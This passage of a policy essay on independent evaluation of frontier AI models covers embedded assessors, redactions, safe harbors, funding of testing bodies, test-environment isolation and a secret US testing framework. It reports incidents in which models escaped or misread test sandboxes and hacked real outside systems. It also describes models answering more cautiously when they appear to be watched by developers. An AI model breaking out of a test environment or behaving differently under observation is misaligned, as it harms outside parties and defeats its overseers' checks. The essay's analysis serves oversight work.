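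OpenAI's programme gives its assessors much more than a public interface, but it isn't what Sam Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the programme isn't what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agreed.

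The most damaging restriction is that Transluce may publish results only about models that are already public, even though it will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face incident involved internal models, so the public would not hear from Transluce about the next model of that kind. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted report.

Redactions can also make a finding uninformative. An assessor might write that a monitor missed 40 of 100 planted attacks. If the developer removes the numbers as confidential, readers learn only that the monitor has weaknesses, which is true of every monitor. Apollo's terms offer some protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a conclusion just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its findings. Employees' statements are harder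 to publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent proof before publishing that. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Developers have a good reason to ask evaluators to delay publication, since describing an unrepaired security hole helps attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems before publication. But the delay needs a limit. If an evaluator finds a problem on the last day of a review and waits 90 days to publish, a common period in software security, the model could be on sale for three months before customers hear about it.

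No contract term matters much if the developer can end the arrangement when it dislikes a report. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, a small staff, and social ties to AI companies. The October terms, which came out a month later, remove the veto but don't make METR a regulator. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, a difference Anthropic leaves out when it compares its embedded team to them.

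A contract could still discourage retaliation by running for at least a year and letting the developer end it early only for a published reason, such as a security breach. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a route for serious concerns to reach the board and, if the board doesn't act, a government body. Transluce has taken an easier step that any evaluator could copy, publishing what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

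Embedded assessors still need their own tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Transluce may use some of its own tests at OpenAI, but its staff will work on OpenAI's devices and infrastructure. An assessor with a valuable private test set should therefore run it in an enclave or not bring it.

### Who is left out

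All these arrangements favour organisations that developers already know and that can afford the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. It distinguished authority over a test's design from authority over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

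Kenya's institute, the network's only African member, took part in a 2025 exercise on AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Its researchers wrote new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models, whereas the institutes that led the exercises also ran them. Among the African projects, those that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent.

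The records show how a standards body could invite many countries to contribute test items but let only a few of them decide which models to test, how to score the answers and what to publish. They don't prove that Kenya couldn't have run the tests by itself. Letting every contributor rerun the test on the same models and publish its own analysis would be an easy improvement.

### Testing without permission

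Researchers who have no agreement with the developer can still study a released model, but testing its safeguards usually means trying to get past them, which may break the developer's terms of use. Adan and colleagues note that these researchers risk losing their access or facing legal threats. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish research done in good faith and within set rules. It has to cover both lawsuits and account suspensions, because a researcher whose account is suspended mid-study can't finish the work. Longpre and colleagues proposed both protections in 2024.

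Developers already make similar promises to people who look for ordinary security holes. In the 2024 terms of its bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting such holes, OpenAI offered safe harbor for vulnerability research that follows its guidelines. This clearly covers research into a flaw that exposes customers' passwords, but it may not cover a study showing that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

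A developer's promise also can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems a test happens to reach. Full immunity would be a mistake because a test can involve people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer of the software project in the UK institute's July test. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrower safe harbors that apply only to people who follow established good practice.

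Evaluators who do have permission need legal protection too. Charnock and colleagues suggest writing a safe harbor and the right to report wrongdoing into the contract. They also warn that a court can force the disclosure of an auditor's records. In one case, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Developers who know this may put less in writing, or show evaluators less of what they write.

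### Why developers set limits

Developers worry most about theft, because every remote account with deep access is another way for an attacker to reach a model's weights. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on site, where no password has to travel over the internet. Bank inspectors in Europe already work this way, with read-only access and locked rooms on the bank's premises.

Leaks of know-how are harder to prevent. An evaluator who works in a developer's office for months will overhear things and might later join a competitor. Contracts can require a waiting period before such a move, as US law does for some senior bank examiners. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strict enough rules, an embedded evaluator could be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

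The developer has good reason to control helpful-only versions closely, since people could misuse a model that answers every question about pathogens. It can vet the evaluator's staff, log what they do and keep the model on its own premises, provided the two sides agree in advance on who can read the logs and when.

Evaluators also use computing power and the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce this burden. Developers should weigh it against the consequences of missing a problem. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that it had temporarily slowed model development and suffered costly delays to its research.

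Fear of embarrassment is a poor reason for a developer to limit access, since an evaluator's job is to find faults. But voluntary access is unfair to developers that grant it, because they risk bad publicity and lawsuits that developers who refuse avoid. A legal duty on all developers to grant access would remove the advantage of refusing.

### What the law requires

Current laws require some outside evaluation but leave most of the terms to developers. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. It allows exceptions, for example when a developer has searched early and found nobody suitable.

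Illinois' SB 315, from 2026, requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. These developers must also hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law. The developer chooses the auditor, who could confirm without testing any models that the company had followed its published plan.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Release testing misses this kind of risk, but the requirement covers only the developer's own assessments and doesn't oblige the developer to give anyone access to check them.

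The strongest right of access is in the EU's AI Act, and the US Congress has passed no equivalent. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has received are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

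## Who builds the tests, who runs them and who pays

A standards body with the right to inspect a model also needs tests to run on it. Government institutes, nonprofits and companies that sell services to developers already build tests, and the planned Standards Authority would add an industry-funded body. These organizations differ in what they know, how much they can spend, whether they can make a developer cooperate, and what they stand to lose by failing a model.

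### Four kinds of builder

Government institutes are best placed to have legal power and classified knowledge about weapons. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) explain in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that the EU's AI Office could respond to a bad test result by asking the developer for safeguards, removing the model from the market or, in extreme cases, imposing a fine. They proposed a vetted group of independent researchers to keep the standards for such tests up to date. This would also help the AI Office, since a fine based on a badly designed test would be hard to defend.

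CAISI has no such powers and not much money. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, a third of it from a temporary loan. A technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so the whole budget would pay for about 43. The think tank estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic work and $84 million for everything the Trump administration has asked of it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration requested an increase for CAISI from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall from $844 million to $729 million.

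Britain has invested more than the United States. DSIT, the department that runs UK AISI, reports that the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

Governments also have conflicts of interest. NIST justified CAISI's larger budget partly by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An institute with that goal may find it awkward to fail an American model just before a Chinese one comes out.

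An industry-funded body could pay higher salaries and would not depend on Congress for funding. Fortune (2026) called Hassabis's proposal politically astute, because the administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis's essay that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Without government backing, an industry-funded body can only withhold its approval.

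Nonprofits have some of the best specialists, but they depend on donors for money and on developers for access. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. By its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. MLCommons has developers among its members, and OpenAI has commissioned tests from Epoch AI.

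Scale AI, which wrote SWE-bench Pro, can recruit experts faster than any of these organisations because it already pays many of them to write training data. But its customers include the developers whose models it ranks, and in 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive. Scale AI would now have trouble convincing Meta's rivals that its tests are fair, even if they are.

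| Builder | Main strength | Source of money | Legal power | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Knowledge of weapons and security | Taxes | Strong in the EU, weak in the US | Governments also promote and buy AI |
| Industry-funded body | Can pay competitive salaries | Developers' fees | Whatever a government lends it | The firms that pay are the firms it tests |
| Nonprofit | Specialists in evaluation | Donations and some commissions | None | Needs developers' goodwill for access |
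| Company that sells to developers | A large pool of paid experts | Sales | None | Ranks its own customers |

### What OpenAI got for funding FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a math benchmark of hundreds of original problems written by professional mathematicians. At the time, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch posted a new version of its paper that acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time.

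Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. The public learned of this in January 2025, when a contributor to the online forum LessWrong complained about the secrecy. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. It had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI developer was funding the project, and it had not named OpenAI.

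OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch was preparing a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get, but hadn't finished it when OpenAI published its score.

Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power, on a different selection of problems, so the difference in scores doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer that holds a test can benefit without training on it, for example by noticing which branches of mathematics come up most and buying practice problems in those.

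Epoch promised to tell contributors at the start of a project who was funding it and who could see the data. It now publishes how many problems OpenAI has, and it withheld some Tier 4 problems from the company. These are improvements, although OpenAI still received more than half of Tier 4.

A testing body could accept developers' money on stricter terms. It should publish the contract before anyone writes a test item, and the funder should neither own nor see the items. Contributors also need to know who is paying, since some might refuse to write free-standing problems for a developer at any price.

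### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence that payment rules change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor each year, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants, picked about half at random, and changed the rules for those plants for two years:

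1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, for example, when the true figure was 59%. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so most of them evidently already knew how to do an honest audit.

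Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate readings, made the largest reductions.

An AI testing body could copy this quite closely. Developers would pay into a pool, the body would assign an evaluator to each new model, and a second evaluator would repeat a random part of the work. If five of the first evaluator's results are false and the second evaluator repeats a fifth of the work, the chance of rechecking at least one false result is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

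The results are hard to apply to AI, mainly because nobody has an instrument that measures the ability to break into computer networks the way an engineer's probe measures what comes out of a chimney. If one evaluator reports a 2% success rate and another reports 15%, the second may just have used better tools. Paying evaluators to agree could then reward both for running the same shallow test. To avoid this, the body could occasionally give evaluators a model that it has secretly trained to hide a skill, and pay those who find the skill.

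Random assignment also requires several evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had enough auditing firms, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model for deception or hacking, and some already work closely with one developer. The experiment also changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show which changes a standards body could leave out. And the factories cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them, a power the Standards Authority doesn't have.

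### FINRA and Euro NCAP

FINRA is an example of industry funding that firms can't withhold. Brokerages pay fees set by formula, and because most have to be members, they can't respond to a harsh inspection by leaving. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

Despite these protections, FINRA missed two enormous frauds, and a committee of its board examined the failures in 2009. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. Staff were unsure whether the certificates fell within their authority. Bernard Madoff had once served on the predecessor's board. FINRA inspected his brokerage, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business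 that it had no power to examine. A body that could test AI models only before their public release would have a similar gap in its authority over models that developers use internally.

Courts have also limited what FINRA may do on its own. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through an expedited procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would probably face the same legal challenge, so it would need a government agency that can review its decisions within days.

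FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. But if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI shared the Standards Authority's costs equally, any one of them could take away a third of the Authority's budget by leaving. A levy fixed for several years, with a year's spending in reserve, would weaken a company's threat to leave.

Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, operates without compulsory membership. Its members are governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers, and carmakers have no vote. Manufacturers pay for many of the tests, but Euro NCAP controls the procedure. It buys some cars anonymously from dealers, and for models not yet on sale it can choose cars from the production line, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to submit a specially strengthened car.

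Carmakers attacked the early Euro NCAP tests as so severe that no car could get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. The ratings also predict fairly well how people fare in real crashes. *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) found that the risk of death was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star ones, give or take 32 percentage points.

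Critics of Euro NCAP complain that manufacturers design cars for its published procedures and that a single star rating combines too many things. Ratings also depend on when a car was tested. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, because the tests had become much harder while the car had changed little. Euro NCAP labels ratings from different years as not comparable, but a buyer who sees only the stars may not know that.

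A similar American programme found that carmakers can prepare too narrowly for a crash test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had done well in a crash on the driver's side. Only one did as well. The institute then added the passenger side to its ratings, which gave manufacturers a reason to reinforce it.

Euro NCAP has influence because car buyers read its ratings and can choose a safer car. Ratings would work the same way for AI models that businesses buy for accuracy or reliability. They would work badly for the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons, because the people most at risk from a dangerous model are usually not its customers.

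### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei wants the law to make testing compulsory, but he opposes a pause in development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for legislation published on 30 November, proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI systems improving themselves without people, and control over the pace of the whole field.

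*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal in which government agencies, organisations they license, or both would test every frontier model for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could stop a developer from releasing a model, training it or using it internally. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

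Licensing evaluators doesn't settle who chooses them. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had developers hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, just as Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors before the experiment. Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the rest. The agency that issues the licences should therefore also assign the evaluators.

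The evaluators also have to exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal that OpenAI made at about the same time as Anthropic's for describing how federal law would override state law in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessors that everything else would depend on.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. They note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those anyone can download and modify.

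Sacks is right that testing costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If testing a model costs $2 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4% of it, and a start-up with $10 million spends 20%. But a law can exempt start-ups. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the company earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Hassabis would also exempt models below the frontier. With thresholds like these, most of the businesses Sacks describes would not pay for tests.

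Capture in the usual sense, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a bigger danger, and it doesn't require high costs. The companies can supply the regulator's staff, help write its tests and then describe the results as official approval. If three developers help write a hacking test and a fourth, such as Cohere, does not, the three will know which skills it covers and which tools it allows. The fourth then starts at a disadvantage even if there are no fees. Private test items written without any of the four would remove most of that disadvantage.

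Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows every company can protect the leader. That is a good reason to keep Anthropic out of the design of the tests, but it doesn't make compulsory testing a bad idea.

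### Specialists, computing and human comparisons

A body that runs its own tests has to compete for staff with the companies it judges. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. A testing body needs someone who can question each kind of specialist at Google and recognise an evasive answer, though it doesn't need as many engineers as Google has.

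The Institute for Progress based its estimate on a government salary of $195,200 and acknowledged that senior researchers would need more. People do accept less money for public work; UK AISI's leaders, for example, include former heads of teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring from developers brings in knowledge that the body can't get elsewhere, but some recruits will still own shares in their former employer, and a failed test could lower the value of those shares. The body should require these recruits to sell their shares or bar them from working on that company's models.

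Writing new test items is another large expense. The Institute for Progress assumed that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", so most of the people who build them could later move to other work. That looks much too optimistic, since FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted 14 months. At $350,000 each, the 20 to 81 full-time staff estimated earlier for replacing items would cost between $7 million and about $28 million a year, and the higher figure equals CAISI's entire requested budget for 2027.

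The think tank set computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million of the $84 million budget. If CAISI tested 40 models a year, it would have roughly $140,000 for each. A single hacking test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would use it all at $140 per attempt, leaving nothing for biology tests. Attackers may spend far more than that on one valuable target. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises UK AISI's view that a result on cyber risk means little without the computing budget behind it, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

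Collecting human scores to compare models with is also expensive. In 2025, METR collected 563 attempts by skilled people at tasks from HCAST, a set of 189 tasks in software, cybersecurity and related fields. The attempts took more than 1,500 hours, which at $100 an hour would cost more than $150,000, not counting the cost of finding the people. For a fair comparison, the people need the same tools and instructions as the model. The standards body should finish collecting these scores before any model arrives for testing.

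For a biology test, it may be more useful to compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a web search. Suppose 20% of novices complete a laboratory task without the model. The standards body would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need a laboratory, safety training and harmless substitutes for dangerous microbes.

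Models may answer differently depending on who appears to be testing them. Krywko reports that Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI developer. A body running its own tests should therefore avoid identifying itself in its prompts and vary the supposed user.

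### When a test reaches real systems

A model being tested for hacking can attack any system it can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

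Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The causes differed. Anthropic's testers thought they had sealed the test environment. OpenAI's models escaped from their environment and then broke into Hugging Face. UK AISI had left internet access on in the test that ended with an attack on a real software project. A testing body has to prepare for each of these causes. It also can't rely on a model to hold back from a real target, even if it has been told the target is real, since telling Claude Mythos 5 this in the British replays made no difference to the rate of attacks.

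Checking for a misconfiguration takes fairly little work. Before the model starts, testers can run an ordinary program inside the environment that tries to contact a long list of outside addresses. If even one replies, the test doesn't begin. They should repeat the check after every change to the set-up, because an engineer who opens a connection to install a tool may forget to close it.

A test environment can't be completely isolated if the model runs on its developer's servers, because it needs a connection to them. The body can route that connection through a separate machine that passes text between the model and its tools and rejects everything else. The machine that monitors the traffic should also be able to cut the power if something unexpected gets out. If the body has the weights or runs the whole test in an enclave, it can remove the connection.

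Sealing a test also makes it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested, for example if every website outside a simulated company fails to load. Testers can fill the environment with copied websites, years of invented email and simulated users who make mistakes. This work is slow, and a government institute with experienced security staff probably has its greatest advantage over a small nonprofit here. If a test needs a live target, the body should get the owner's written consent and have somebody watching who can stop the run.

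### What to buy and what to own

A testing body can hire contractors to draft test items, recruit people for comparison groups and build simulated networks. Much of the software it needs is free, including UK AISI's Inspect, a widely used platform for running evaluations. Hassabis expected his standards body to encourage outside auditors who would help with assessments and new tests.

Computing is easy to buy, but buying it from Google or Microsoft creates a conflict of interest, because they own some of the largest clouds and also develop AI. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, reports that under Hassabis's plan the private sector would provide most of the infrastructure and talent. It would be safer for developers to give the body money than machines. If Google donated machines, it could see how much computing each test uses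 and might be able to delay a rival's tests by reporting a shortage.

The body must own the final selection of items, the answer keys and the reserve. Three contractors can each supply 2,000 draft items without knowing which 1,000 of the 6,000 the body will use. The body should also set the pass marks and keep complete records of each test, so it can check a contractor's grading later or change contractors without starting again.

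The standards body also needs enough of its own specialists to repeat part of any test. If an outside evaluator reports no success in 300 attempts at a hacking task, the body's staff should be able to run another 30 attempts on the same model with different tools and read the results. Without these specialists, the body can't tell good contractors from bad ones. For a test that covers three fields, a core of five specialists per field and ten engineers to run the systems would cost about $9 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate. I would treat that as a minimum.

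### Whether 30 days is enough

The 30-day limit is older than Hassabis's essay. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* notes that an executive order in June sought voluntary access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, to test advanced cyber capabilities. Both the order and the essay make 30 days the maximum, so a developer could release a model two days after handing it over and still have taken part.

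For a new version of a familiar model, a full 30 days is probably enough if the tests, the human comparisons and the sealed environments are ready on the first day. The body might spend three days checking the connection and the model version, two weeks running tests and improving its tools, a week reading the records, and the rest repeating doubtful results and hearing the developer's objections.

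More computing power can't shorten every part of this schedule. A standards body can run 300 attempts at once, but it learns which tools to change only after they finish. If each attempt takes an agent three days, the body can fit four rounds of improvement into two weeks. A laboratory study with novices takes longer than the whole review, and so does building a new test for an ability nobody expected the model to have.

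Reviews also overlap. If five developers each submit four models a year and each review takes 30 days, an average of 1.6 reviews will be under way at any time. If submissions arrive at random, four or more reviews will overlap about 8% of the time. In practice, developers often release models within days of their rivals, which makes overlap more likely. When four or more reviews overlap, a body with staff for two would have to rush some or make developers wait.

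A better rule would set a minimum review period as well as a maximum, and count the days only from when the evaluators have working access to the final version. The body could extend the review for a specific reason, such as a rising success rate in the last round of a hacking test, and the developer could appeal the extension through a quick process. The body should also get earlier versions during training, so that it can prepare its tools and spend the last 30 days checking what has changed.

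## Who checks a test that is secret

Suppose the answer key to the flaw-finding test lists the flaw in program 63 on line 41, when it is really on line 14. If the test were public, somebody would probably notice within weeks, because developers look closely at the questions their models get wrong. Keeping the test private stops developers from gaming it, but also from correcting such mistakes, so the error can last for years, and every model that finds the real flaw loses a point.

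A private test can also measure the wrong thing, for example by rewarding knowledge of one programming language more than skill at finding flaws. Staff could favour a company by giving its model extra attempts or by moving the pass mark after seeing the scores, and a rival that suspected this would have no evidence. A developer whose model fails can't tell whether the model is unsafe, the answer key is wrong or the tester's software crashed.

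In the summer of 2026, the US government made this problem worse than necessary by keeping both its test and most of the rules for using it secret.

### The American framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic spying agency, decides which models have crossed that threshold after consulting other officials.

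The same departments had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would help choose these partners. The order describes the benchmarking process as classified, but doesn't describe the framework that way. It also bars reading this part as authority for compulsory licensing.

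Axios reported on 3 August that officials had finished the framework, and the White House showed it to selected companies the next day. Everyone else would have to guess what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some of the contents leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models. During the review, a developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

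Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which obliges agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the order had made only the benchmarking method secret. The group wanted the records by the end of the month, partly because California's legislature was considering AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

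The government released 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly everything of interest was blacked out except the names of two officials involved. The two sides then reached an agreement over the records, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported at the start of November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

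Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and refused, in a letter of 30 October, to release any part of them. One was the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another was a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 were messages to developers, nearly all of them emails, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of 6 November.

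### Secret questions and secret rules

The government has given several reasons for its secrecy. In August its defenders cited national security and said the framework was still changing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. An unnamed White House official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the government had to "broadcast them to everyone". By October the government was arguing that disclosure could gravely damage national security. It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the privacy of presidential and legal advice, and the confidentiality of customer lists.

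The national security argument relies on an exemption that covers only properly classified information, but in August the official referred to the framework as unclassified. That remark doesn't settle the case, because American rules sometimes let an agency classify a document after someone has requested it. The claim that the framework is still changing is a weaker argument. MLCommons publishes its rules for AILuminate and revises them in later versions, and the White House could do the same.

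Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Chilson's distinction is close to the earlier one between a test's content and its design, but it also covers the rules for using the result.

| Part of the American programme | Status | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
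| Hacking tasks and answers | Classified | Strong, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them |
| Threshold for a covered model | Part of the classified process | Moderate, since a developer could aim just below an exact number |
| Names of trusted partners | Withheld | Moderate, since thieves could target them to reach an unreleased model |
| How the government picks trusted partners | Unpublished | Weak, since general criteria reveal neither names nor tasks |
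| Duties of developers and reviewers | Shown only to participants | Weak, since the companies being judged already know them |

Hiding the last two mostly hurts people outside the process. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' worry that the government might be deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. Early access to a strong hacking model lets a company fix its own weaknesses before its competitors can fix theirs, so being chosen as a partner is worth money. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) said the administration had a history of playing companies off against each other for favourable treatment. None of this proves favouritism in the choice of partners, but an honest official would find the charge just as hard to disprove.

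Other critics object to the benchmark's secrecy. In The Morning Dispatch's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute says the public can't scrutinise the quality or relevance of tests it never sees. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish their criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for public, standardised safety benchmarks. But a body that used only public benchmarks would run into the contamination and overfitting described earlier. A standards body needs some public tests for comparison and a way to check its private ones.

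The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes one such way in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Its main complaint is that the NSA helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. It wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

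This would be an improvement, but a centre that depends on the Defense Department for contracts may hesitate to criticise the NSA, which is part of that department. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), another of the think tank's papers, proposes a more independent arrangement, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opt in would fund this through fees, but because the fees are voluntary, a company could stop paying.

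CAISI, which might have been a natural outside check on the NSA, has also become more secretive. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that the centre, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but it also makes it harder to publish findings that the White House would dislike.

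### How often tests are wrong

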